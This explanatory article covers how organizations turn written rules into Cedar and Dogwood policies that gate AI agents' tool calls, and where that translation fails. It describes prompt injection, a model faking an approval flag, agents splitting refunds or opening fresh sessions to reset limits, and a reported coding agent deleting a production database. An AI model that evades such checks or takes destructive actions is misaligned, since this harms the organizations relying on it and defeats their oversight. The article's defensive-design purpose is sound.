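# Errors in turning organizational rules into enforceable policies for AI agents

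## How an organization's rule becomes a check on an agent's actions

Most of an organization's rules about what its AI agents may do start out as ordinary sentences, such as "large refunds need a manager's approval" or "contractors may not open payroll files." Software cannot enforce a sentence like that, so someone has to rewrite it in a formal language. A program can then check each of the agent's actions against the rewritten rule and allow or block the action. The rewritten rule can permit more or less than the organization intended, and the agent then works within the wrong limits until someone notices.

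An AI agent here is a language model that calls tools. A tool is any function that other software offers the model, such as a mailbox search or a refund. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which the user states a task and the model calls one tool after another until the task is complete. In their example, a user wants to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary, which takes an email search, some retrieval and a write to local storage. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, a surrounding program called the orchestrator runs the tool.

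### Why the limits sit outside the model

Organizations put limits in the model's instructions, which affect what the agent is likely to attempt but do not determine what happens if it attempts something they forbid. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the same prompt can yield different outputs, so a model enforcing its own limits refuses a forbidden action only with some probability. If it refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases in which it fails. No one can prove that a language model will always follow a policy, although engineers can prove this for some conventional software.

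Attackers can also manipulate the model directly through prompt injection, by planting text in an email or a web page that the model treats as an instruction. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, two scientists at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, advise treating the model as an untrusted actor. The model can affect the outside world only through the orchestrator, so the system AWS sells places the check at the tool call.

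They also weigh the alternatives. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust than instructions, but they scatter the rules across many programs, which makes the rules hard to audit. Permission prompts, which ask a person to approve a single agent action before it runs, suit critical operations, but as the main control they take away the agent's autonomy and wear out the people who answer them. AWS has a commercial interest because it sells a product in this area. However, Christodorescu and colleagues, most of whom work at universities or at Google, largely agree that making the model itself more resistant is worthwhile and rarely enough.

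### From intent to enforced policy

The process begins with intent, which is everything the organization wants to allow or forbid, even if nobody has written it down. For example, a company that lets its support staff issue refunds does not want them to refund their own purchases, whether or not the handbook mentions it. The written rule states that intent in ordinary language, and the formal policy expresses the rule in a language a machine can evaluate.

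Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) make a similar distinction in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call the written rule a "natural language policy" and the machine's version a "digital policy", which consists of "access control rules that compile directly into machine executable codes or signals". They warn that natural-language policies may be ambiguous and hard to encode. In one example, a hospital rule allows only authorized medical personnel to access a patient's medical record. In digital form, the system checks a label on the document (record type) and a label on the person (personnel type), and refuses to let "Non-Medical Support Staff" read the record. This version omits the "authorized" condition. A nurse from another ward has an acceptable personnel type,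 but the example doesn't specify whether that nurse should see the file. The guide lists the translation from natural language to digital policy among the topics it does not treat in detail.

A formal policy has no effect until someone attaches it to identities and resources. A rule about managers, for example, needs a record of who is a manager. Identity and access management (IAM), the system that decides what each person, program or agent may do, usually stores that record as a role, a named set of permissions that any of them can take on. Hu and colleagues give the example of two organizations that use "Job Lead" and "Task Lead" for equivalent roles, so a policy written for one title doesn't cover the other until someone maps the two.

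Each permission also has a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers. Security engineers aim for least privilege, the principle that an actor should hold only the permissions its task needs. For an agent, those permissions can change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then asks it to summarize the same issue. The agent needs write access to one comment box for the first task and no write access for the second.

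The last component in the chain is the enforcement point, which intercepts a request and allows or denies it. Hu and colleagues divide this work between a "policy decision point", which computes the answer, and a "policy enforcement point", which carries it out. The enforced policy is what the running system allows and denies after all the rules, roles, credentials and settings combine. It alone determines what the agent can do, although nobody writes it directly.

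### How Amazon's gateway decides a request

AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Its policy service left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The enforcement point is a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* includes a worked refund request, which runs like this:

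1. The agent calls the tool `process_refund` with two arguments, order 12345 and amount 450. A token comes with the call. It is a signed record of who the user is, in this case `user-123`, and of facts about that user such as a role.
2. The gateway assembles an authorization request with four parts: the principal (`user-123`), the action (the refund tool), the resource (this gateway) and the context (the two arguments). The facts in the token become tags on the principal.
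3. A policy engine compares the request with every policy that applies to it.
4. The gateway passes the call on to the tool or refuses it, and logs the decision.

The policies are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for this purpose. Each one is either a permit or a forbid. Each specifies a principal, an action and a resource, and can add conditions under `when` and `unless`. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for combining them:

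- If any forbid policy matches the request, the decision is deny.
- If no forbid policy matches and at least one permit policy does, the decision is allow.
- If no policy matches, the decision is deny.

Engineers call the first line "forbid overrides permit" and the last one "default deny", which means that a system refuses a request unless a rule permits it. An engine with no policies therefore denies everything, as AWS notes in its *Policy authoring guide*. The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. AWS has proved all three properties for Cedar, and its general IAM system for cloud accounts has them too.

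Under this scheme, a missing permit rule is easier to notice than a missing forbid rule. If the author forgets a permit, the agent cannot do its job and somebody complains, but everything appears to work when the author forgets a forbid that should have limited a broad permit.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar policy on the gateway can refer to the caller's identity and tags, the tool, the gateway, the tool's inputs and little else. A policy cannot refer to "customers in good standing" unless the token or the refund tool's inputs include that fact. Enforcement also depends as much on settings outside the policy as on its text. Switching the engine to log-only mode leaves the policy text unchanged, but the engine then records its decisions without blocking anything.

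### The refund rule, written out

Take the rule "support agents may refund customers, but large refunds need a manager". Anyone who works in a shop would understand it. Here is one Cedar-style version:

```
// Support staff and managers may issue refunds
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<refund-gateway>"
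)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  ["support", "manager"].contains(principal.getTag("role"))
                                 // who is a "support agent"?
};

// Large refunds need a manager
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<refund-gateway>"
)
when {
  context.input.amount > 500     // what is "large"? per order? per day?
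}
unless {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "manager"
                                 // who is a "manager"? what is approval?
};
```

Four requests show how the two policies combine:

| Caller's role | Amount | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| support | $450 | yes | no | allow |
| support | $2,000 | yes | yes | deny |
| manager | $2,000 | yes | no | allow |
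| warehouse | $20 | no | no | deny |

The manager's permission comes from the first policy. The `unless` clause in the second only lifts the prohibition and does not grant permission. If "manager" were removed from the list in the first policy, managers could not issue any refunds. This is easy to miss because the second policy appears to let managers issue them.

Whoever wrote this had to decide several things that the sentence leaves open. "Large" became more than $500, though the company may have meant $200, or half the price of the order. The boundary is also easy to get wrong. The example in *Understanding Cedar policies* starts from a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" and codes it as `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. Units can cause errors too. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the refund tool takes a bare integer, and only a line of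 description specifies that the unit is dollars. With a tool that counted in cents, the same 500 would mean $5.

The limit also applies to each request separately, so an agent can split a $2,000 refund into four $500 refunds without violating the policy. A limit per order or per day depends on earlier refunds, but plain Cedar evaluates only the current request. Enforcing such a limit requires the extension described in AWS's *Temporal policies*.

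The check treats anyone whose token carries the role "manager" as a manager. It therefore accepts the warehouse manager but rejects the senior clerk who runs the desk on Sundays. The company may have meant the manager of the person making the request.

Approval is the hardest of these. The policy above requires a manager to make the request, whereas many companies would want a clerk to prepare the refund and a manager to approve it. If the tool had another input, `managerApproved`, and the policy permitted large refunds when it was true, the model would fill in that input itself. The AWS scientists' post on Cedar distinguishes facts in the token, which the model cannot alter, from inputs, which come from the model's own call. Letting the model supply the refund amount does little harm, because the tool pays out the same number that the engine checked. Nothing similar ties `managerApproved`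 to a real approval, so the model can set it to true with no manager involved. A sound version needs a record of the approval that a manager can create and the agent cannot. The company also has to decide whether a manager may approve a refund that the same manager requested. Separation of duties, the rule that no single actor both sets or approves a permission and uses it, would forbid that, but the refund rule does not mention it.

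Even the term "support agents" is now ambiguous, since it could cover both employees and software. The rule's author presumably meant employees. If the software agent uses an employee's token, the policy applies that employee's limits to it. If it runs under its own identity with the role "support", it can issue the same refunds as a clerk, faster than any clerk could, though the company may never have decided to give it that power.

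Vendors now offer to do some of this work. AgentCore can draft Cedar policies from plain English, and on December 1, 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that turns a company's guidelines into binding rules and uses mathematical proof to check that agents stay within them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Such a proof is a form of verification, which means checking that a formal policy has a stated property, such as that nobody without the manager role can refund more than $500 in one request. Validation means checking that the formal policy matches what the organization meant. A proof about the refund policy cannot settle whether the company wanted the $500 limit to apply per request or per day. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, seemed to concede this at the company's conference the week of the preview, when he told consulting firms that customers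 would need their help, and their knowledge of the business, to put such tools in place (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*).

Errors can enter at any point between the intent and the enforcement point. They fall into five kinds:

1. The policy follows the letter of the written rule and misses the intent.
2. The enforcing system cannot express the rule, or has the rule and does not enforce it.
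3. Each rule is sound singly, and together they allow or block something nobody chose.
4. The enforced policy grants access that the intent does not, which is excess permission.
5. The policy was right once, and a gap has opened since without anyone deciding on it, which is policy drift.

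## The letter of a rule and its intent

A formal policy can match a written rule word for word and still be wrong in cases where the rule's purpose calls for a different answer than its wording gives. An enforcement point checks only the wording. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) defines the letter of a law as its literal meaning and the spirit as its perceived intention. It reports that people blame someone who violates the spirit of a law even if that person has not technically broken the letter.

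Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. The rule "Contractors may not open payroll files" is both. It blocks a contractor hired to repair the payroll system, but it permits an employee's agent to copy the payroll table into a project folder that contractors can read, since no contractor has opened a payroll file.

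Three other faults look similar. The rule "the agent may delete old drafts and attachments" can suffer from all of them:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The words give no clear answer | Is a draft from five weeks ago "old"? |
| Ambiguity | The words have two readings | May the agent delete all attachments, or only old ones? |
| Coding error | The words are clear and the code departs from them | The company defined "old" as 90 days and the programmer typed 90 hours |
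| Letter–intent gap | The code matches clear words, and the result is one the company does not want | The agent deletes a two-year-old draft contract that the company needs for a lawsuit |

Asking the rule's author usually clears up vagueness and ambiguity, and comparing the code with the text finds coding errors. Even with both checks, the draft contract would be deleted unless someone thought of the lawsuit. The draft is old by any definition, the author would confirm that old drafts may be deleted, and the code matches the text.

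Coding errors can still do serious damage. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched data to find people the government had supposedly overpaid in welfare. Legal errors in the system produced hundreds of thousands of false debts and led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion, according to *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023).

### Hart's park and Fuller's truck

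The standard example comes from a 1958 *Harvard Law Review* article by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A rule forbids taking vehicles into a public park. Hart thought the rule plainly covers cars, but that bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are debatable. In his view, a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of cases that the meaning does not settle. Someone deciding one of these cases has to draw on other considerations, such as the rule's purpose.

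Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, argued in reply to Hart that the easy cases only look easy because we already have a purpose in mind when we read the rule. In his example, some local patriots want to mount a truck from the Second World War, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but few people would think that the town made the rule to keep memorials out. The example is a problem for a programmer who hopes to code the core and send only the penumbra to a person, because even a case in the core can depend on the rule's purpose.

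Another of his examples is a rule that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. A passenger whose train is late dozes off at three in the morning, sitting upright on a bench. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. By the letter of the rule, only the passenger has committed an offence, although the rule presumably exists to stop people from using the station as a bedroom.

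Courts can depart from the literal wording of a rule. Witt and colleagues quote the leading Australian case, from 1998, in which the judges held that the legal meaning of a provision ordinarily matches its grammatical meaning, "But not always". The context, the consequences or the purpose may require a different reading.

A policy engine has no such discretion, and Fuller's truck shows why sending uncertain cases to a person is not enough. A system built that way would refer the roller skates to a person because it could not classify them with confidence. But it would correctly classify the truck as a vehicle and refuse it without referring it to anyone.

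### Why no rule covers every case

A careful author could add an exception for memorials, but would then need others for ambulances and gardeners' vans. Economists who study contracts explain why such lists never end. Nobody writes a complete contract, which would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. People can't foresee every circumstance, and many of those they can foresee are too unlikely to be worth drafting for. Some conditions that matter, such as whether a worker made a real effort, are also hard for a court to verify.

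Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They focused mainly on reward functions, the scores that engineers use to train AI systems, but a formal policy is incomplete for the same reasons. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase appears in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker would walk around the vase even though the worker's contract doesn't mention vases.

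Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a contract with a human worker works because the worker fills its gaps with implied terms, drawn from law, custom and a sense of what the employer would say if asked. Courts do something similar when they read unwritten terms into an agreement. Workers fill these gaps so routinely that employers may notice only when they stop. In a "work-to-rule" protest, employees do exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more, and the work slows down.

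When an organization gives a clerk's job to an agent, it loses some of the clerk's judgment about a rule's unwritten terms, often without deciding to. The model may supply some of those terms, since it learned from human writing, but it does so unreliably. The enforcement point supplies none of them unless the organization adds a classifier that judges intent at run time. The person who writes the policy therefore has to settle in advance what clerks used to settle case by case.

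### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how differently people interpret a rule that seems to need no interpretation. They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits.

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They worked with the speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius during an hour-long drive, and with realistic speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. Working alone, each student had two weeks to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

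The researchers gave three groups different instructions. One group had to implement the letter of the law, and another its intent. The third was briefed aloud on a detailed written specification and worked from it. A computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed the specification for accuracy.

All the programs processed the same drive. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later put the upper end at more than 500 tickets for a one-hour trip in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015). The programs that followed the letter of the law tended to issue the most tickets, far more than a human officer would. Drivers on that route would pass at most two police cars on a given day, and often none. According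 to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers attributed the spread to the programmers' assumptions, above all the choice between penalizing every violation and tolerating minor ones.

Much of the difference came from how programmers defined a single offence. The car's computer took readings continuously, so a driver who stayed slightly over the limit for a minute produced a long run of readings over the limit. A programmer could treat each reading as an offence, treat the whole run as one, or make the penalty depend on how long the run lasted. An officer with a radar gun doesn't face this choice because he or she takes only one reading.

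It was also unclear how much speeding to tolerate. Police usually ignore the first five or ten miles per hour over the limit, but the limit itself includes no such allowance. Practical Ethics notes that hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to exactly that speed. A strict program would therefore have issued tickets to a driver who was trying to obey the law.

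Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators write such laws assuming that enforcement will be expensive and somewhat lenient. If so, a program that enforces the limit perfectly changes the law in practice, even though the text stays the same. The students seem to have sensed this. When the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

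Shay and colleagues reported that the programs from the group with the specification varied less than the others, but still varied. The specification answered questions that each student would otherwise have answered alone. This is a real gain, but agreement among the students is no evidence that the answers are right. If the specification had defined every reading as a separate offence, the group could have agreed on hundreds of tickets. A more detailed specification moves decisions from the programmers to whoever writes it, and other people can at least see those decisions and object. The researchers warned against outsourcing the coding of law, because small details make a large difference and someone with real authority over the rule ought to decide them.

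### Three legally trained coders and one Copyright Act

The speed-limit programmers had no legal training, which might account for some of the spread. The coders in the experiment by Witt and colleagues were three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on turning legislation into code. Over two weeks in late 2020, they coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 in a language called Turnip. A coder in Turnip first defines "atoms", which are statements that can be true or false, such as "this is a computer program", and then combines them into if–then rules.

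In the first week, each of the three coders worked alone on four sections that permit "fair dealing" with copyrighted work for purposes such as study, criticism, parody and news reporting. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on a shared list of key atoms. They then worked separately on three different sections, which cover the nature of copyright and its infringement.

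Witt and colleagues compared the results with a program that looked for matching text. They also repeated the comparison after cleaning the code by hand, which meant standardizing the names and, where possible, repairing rules that would not run. The table shows the average similarity between pairs of coders:

| | Week 1 (no agreed terms) | Week 2 (agreed terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
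| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The 4% and 0% figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the program counted two coders as different if they gave the same condition different names. Cleaning alone raised the first-week match between atoms to about 40%, without any coder changing their mind about the law. Some of the remaining difference was stylistic. One coder covered "research or study" with a single atom, where another used at least eight. For a provision that excludes computer programs, one coder wrote a single rule containing "not", while another wrote a general rule, an exception, and a line giving the exception priority. Witt and colleagues accept both versions as technically sound.

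I would put more weight on the contrast between atoms and rules.

The agreed list made the coders' vocabulary similar, but even after cleaning, they shared well under half of their rules. The experiment had only three coders and used different sections each week, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the meeting.

Some disagreements were about the law itself. The coders struggled with vague terms, sentences that could be parsed in two ways, non-exhaustive lists, and provisions that overlapped with other parts of the Act or with other laws. Witt and colleagues think lawyers can resolve many of these problems by consulting definitions and past cases, except for factual indeterminacy, where the answer depends on facts that are not settled in advance. They also warn that tidying up a rule to suit the programming language can accidentally change its meaning.

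This suggests that a company would benefit from a short meeting to agree on what terms such as "manager" and "refund" mean before anyone writes a policy. The meeting will not settle how the rule should treat an unusual refund.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Another common proposal is to have a lawyer and a programmer work together. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested this by asking 15 teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that gives legal advice. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, mostly students. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. The teams had up to five hours and could use the internet.

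The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and alimony, and certain student debts. Those student debts can be cancelled only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues picked the excerpt because part of it is clear and part is not. Courts agree that each type of debt needs a separate assessment, but use two competing tests for undue hardship.

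Only two of the 15 tools handled the clear part correctly, one from each kind of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. A programmer in one pair said this "doesn't seem right" but that the text seemed to mean it. They had misread the letter of the rule, and a little more attention to its purpose would have exposed the mistake.

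The law students generally understood the structure, but much of that understanding never reached the code. The outlines and flowcharts they gave the programmers often left out what the tool should do for someone with several kinds of debt. The programmers treated these documents as authoritative. When one law student pointed out a fault, the programmer replied that any problem lay in the written questions. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

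The teams made a different kind of mistake with "undue hardship." Six of the nine computer-science teams left the phrase as it was and asked users whether it applied to them. Two borrowed a definition from disability law that concerns employers, and one ignored the exception, so its tool treated all student debt as permanent. All six mixed teams recognized that the phrase needed interpretation, but five defined it more strictly than courts do because the law students believed that software needed sharp boundaries.

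Many of the law students, for example, replaced the "minimal" standard of living in one of the courts' tests with the federal poverty line. Courts have cancelled the loans of many people who live above that line. Another team's tool asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges have allowed debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet. Nobody on these teams meant to make bankruptcy law harsher. The law students knew more about the law's intent than anyone else in the study, but their tools still departed from it.

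Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists would have let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, while none of the six law students would. Escher and colleagues caution that their setting resembles a legal hackathon or a small nonprofit more than a well-funded software company. A company with more time and proper testing would probably catch some of the structural errors. Testing might not catch the stricter hardship standard, since the tools applied it as their designers intended.

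### Do clear, numerical rules avoid the problem?

Many legal scholars hold a version of the view that terms such as "undue hardship" are likely to cause problems, and that an organization should automate only rules with clear terms and numbers. Escher and colleagues describe an influential version by the law professor Harry Surden, who argues that software can model an area of law when officials have so little leeway that outcomes are predictable, as with personal income tax. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, reports a similar view among Australian commentators, who hold that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that provisions calling for judgement need a human decision-maker.

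The objection is right about vagueness. If the limit is $500, nobody needs to debate whether $480 is a large refund. But a speed limit is also a number, and programmers who coded one using numerical data still produced programs that issued anywhere from no tickets to hundreds. The limit specified how fast was too fast, but not what counted as one offence or how much tolerance to allow. The bankruptcy excerpt was also clear that each debt should be treated separately, and 13 of 15 teams still got this wrong.

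*Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), which takes most of its examples from European traffic regulations, argues that laws with numerical provisions are especially prone to undesired mathematical behaviour. Some of these faults could have gone unnoticed even if legislators had written the law in something close to code. A limit on an agent's refunds can have a similar fault. If the policy allows ten refunds per clock hour, the agent can issue ten at 1:59 and ten more at 2:00, or 20 in about a minute.

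The measurement used to enforce a clear rule can also fail. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records a stop because its wheels are not turning.

A number in a rule usually stands in for something else its author cares about. The law students who adopted the poverty line replaced a vague standard with a precise one, which removed the vagueness but created a gap between the rule's letter and its intent. Similarly, a company that wants to prevent fraud and costly mistakes may limit refunds to $500 as a rough proxy for both. The limit stops a clerk from refunding a $510 duplicate charge, which would be harmless, but allows a $490 refund to an accomplice. Few people would think to ask what the $500 limit is meant to do, although a vague rule would at least prompt them to ask what it means.

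A company may reasonably accept blocking some harmless refunds in exchange for a limit that is predictable and easy to check, provided that someone has reviewed which cases the limit handles wrongly. The coders in these experiments could not ask a legislature what it had meant, but a company may be able to ask the author of a refund rule, who can change the rule if the answer reveals a problem. However, legislatures draft statutes far more carefully than most companies write staff handbooks.

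## Rules the enforcing system cannot express or does not enforce

A company can decide exactly what its refund rule means and still fail to enforce it. The policy language or the agent's credential may have no way to express the rule. Or the rule may appear only in a prompt or a handbook, with no enforcement point that applies it. The first error often leads to the second, because people who can't put a rule into the system tend to write it down somewhere else.

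### One request at a time

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Cedar policies are easier to audit because each decision ignores earlier requests. For the same reason, Cedar cannot express a policy that depends on a sequence of actions.

A policy language that can check only the current request cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier events the request doesn't record. For example, a manager may have to approve a large refund before the agent issues it. Approved and unapproved $2,000 refunds can reach the policy engine as identical requests, so the engine must either allow both or deny both. Limits on running totals fail for the same reason, since the third $2,000 transfer looks exactly like the first. So does "send nothing outside after reading confidential data", because an email request doesn't show which files the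 agent opened earlier.

Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer who later co-wrote Dogwood's release announcement, compares two similar-sounding refund rules. The first prohibits refunds above the purchase price, and the second allows only one refund per order. An engine can check only the first from a single request, and only if that request includes a reliable purchase price.

This limit matters more for agents because they choose the order of their actions. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and transfers money to it, and another that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. Each call would pass if checked on its own.

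The usual workaround is to keep the history somewhere else and give the engine a summary. Baldo, Di Gianantonio and colleagues (2026, *Strobilus*) describe a free service that allows each user a fixed number of requests. The Cedar policy permits a request when `principal.counter > 0`. Cedar can read the counter but can't change it, so the application has to subtract one each time. If a programmer adds a second route into the service and forgets the subtraction, the policy text remains correct but requests through that route don't count toward the limit. Baldo and colleagues object that the workaround moves part of the security rule back into application code, which policy languages exist to avoid. Their language, Strobilus, updates the counter after Cedar reaches its decision and before the system acts on it.

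### Conditions on an agent's history

AWS took another approach with Dogwood, the open-source language behind the temporal policies it announced in August 2026. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but Dogwood adds conditions on earlier events in the same session (a series of calls that share a session ID). The gateway records a request event for each tool call, then a response event if the tool succeeds or an error event if the call fails or a policy blocks it.

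AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a rule that refunds over $500 need a supervisor's approval from the last 30 minutes. Adapted to the refund tool described earlier, it looks like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<refund-gateway>"
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }      // a large refund
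unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m                    // earlier in this session
    AgentCore::Action::"ApprovalTool___ask_supervisor"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.orderId: context.input.orderId,   // for the same order
      output.approved: true                   // and the answer was yes
    }
};
```

The `unless temporal` block lifts the prohibition if the approval tool returned "true" for the same order within the past half hour.

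Unlike the `managerApproved` input, this answer comes from the approval tool's output, which the model doesn't write. The company still has to build that tool so that only a supervisor can make it return a yes.

The policy ties the approval to an order but not to an amount, so a supervisor's approval of a $600 refund would also permit a $6,000 refund on the same order. The agent can also reuse the approval until it expires. AWS's documentation has a remedy for each problem. One sample policy accepts an approval to sell shares only if the stock and the number of shares match the sale. Another, in *Authoring temporal policies*, limits an approval to one use by requiring that no transfer has completed since the latest approval.

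Spending limits can also fail when an agent sends several calls at once. InfoQ recounts an example from AWS in which three $2,000 transfers arrive before any of them finishes, under a cap of $5,000. A policy that adds up response events allows all three, because there are no responses yet. A policy that adds up request events denies the third, though it differs from the first policy by only one word. The single-use approval may have a similar weakness, because it counts only completed transfers.

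These conditions are easy to get wrong, even in AWS's own samples. The post on temporal policies limits a banking agent to $60,000 of trades per session, but the printed policy adds up a cost field on price lookups and never counts the trades. The post also requires that the agent lose its power to trade after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. The printed policy does the reverse, permitting trades *unless* an adviser has made contact in the last 15 minutes. Both are coding errors, not limits of the language, and testing each policy against its requirement would expose them.

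### Where the history ends

Even a correct Dogwood policy covers only one session. The caller supplies the session ID, so a caller who reaches a limit can start again from zero in a new session. AWS warns that a per-session limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". An organization can reduce the risk by having the orchestrator assign the ID, so that the model does not control it. However, the organization still cannot use Dogwood on AgentCore to cap a customer's transfers across all sessions, and AWS says that rewording the rule does not help.

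AWS also sets smaller limits, restricting the history to 24 hours, each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, and each policy to three temporal operators. Adding or updating a temporal policy ends current sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history, so an agent that had nearly used up its budget would get the full budget again.

The automated tools that prove properties of Cedar policies don't work on Dogwood's temporal conditions, which InfoQ reports is why AWS created a separate language. A company may therefore have to choose between stating a rule fully and being able to analyse it fully.

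For the rule about confidential data, Dogwood can forbid all outside email once the agent has opened a confidential file, but this also blocks harmless messages. The company cares whether the confidential data influenced the email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called FORGE that tracks which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action. In the paper's example, an agent reads a supplier's document containing a planted instruction, then a sensitive internal file, and then tries to email someone outside. The policy blocks the email because the email may depend on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The policy allows an email that depends only on a public document.

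On AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as an existing method that tracks information flow, and agents completed substantially more of their work. FORGE treats the model as a black box, so it records what may have influenced an action and will sometimes block an email that the sensitive file didn't influence. Its guarantee assumes that the policy matches what the user wants and that the facts given to FORGE are accurate, so the rule doesn't protect the payroll file if nobody has labelled it as sensitive.

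### When the needed fact is missing

A hospital might decide that only the assigned nurse may open a patient's record. The staff rota shows who is assigned to whom, but the access system may receive only a token with the role "nurse". A programmer who has to deliver a working policy will probably test for that role, which lets every nurse in the hospital open every record. The role is then a proxy, an attribute the system has that stands in for one it lacks.

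A closer proxy can still be a poor one. If the token also includes the nurse's ward, the programmer can require that ward to match the patient's. This check still admits every unassigned nurse on the ward, and it now shuts out an assigned nurse on loan from another ward.

The usual checks don't catch the substitution, because the policy compiles, every name in it exists, and the assigned nurse gets access when someone tests it. AWS's tool for drafting Dogwood policies sets aside rules that the language can't express before it translates the rest. AWS explains that such a rule could otherwise become one that "validates cleanly and enforces the wrong thing".

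AWS gives four examples of rules that its tool should set aside. The table pairs each with a proxy that a hurried programmer might choose instead:

| Rule | Why the engine can't enforce it | Tempting proxy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in the customer's best financial interest | It isn't a condition on any particular action | Cap each transfer at $1,000 | Blocks useful large transfers and allows harmful small ones |
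| Remove Social Security numbers from a note before storing it | The engine can allow or deny a call but can't edit it | Refuse any note that contains one | The customer's complaint goes unfiled |
| No wire transfers on weekends or bank holidays | Dogwood has no days of the week and no holiday calendar | Allow transfers only from 9 to 5 | Allows Saturday at noon and blocks Tuesday evening |
| At most ten transfers per customer per day, across all sessions | The history covers one session | Ten transfers per session | The eleventh goes through in a new session |

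A proxy can be a sensible choice. A hospital may prefer to let any nurse open a record, in case of an emergency, and review the logs afterwards. This becomes a problem when the programmer makes that choice alone and the hospital still believes that only assigned nurses have access. AWS's tool returns the policies with a list of the rules it set aside, so the organization can see which rules remain unenforced. It can then reword a rule, enforce it with a different control or leave it to people. The hospital could also connect the rota to the access system so that the policy can test the assignment directly.

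### A token for web domains that could delete a database

Credentials also limit which rules an organization can express. For example, *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) explains that anyone with a connection string for Prisma's hosted database service can read and write the whole database. Prisma's customers can't make the credential read-only or restrict it to certain tables, so a company can't use it to limit an agent to reading the orders table.

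PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into this kind of limit on April 24, 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (Cyber Security News, 2026) summarizes a social media post about the incident by Jer Crane, the company's founder.

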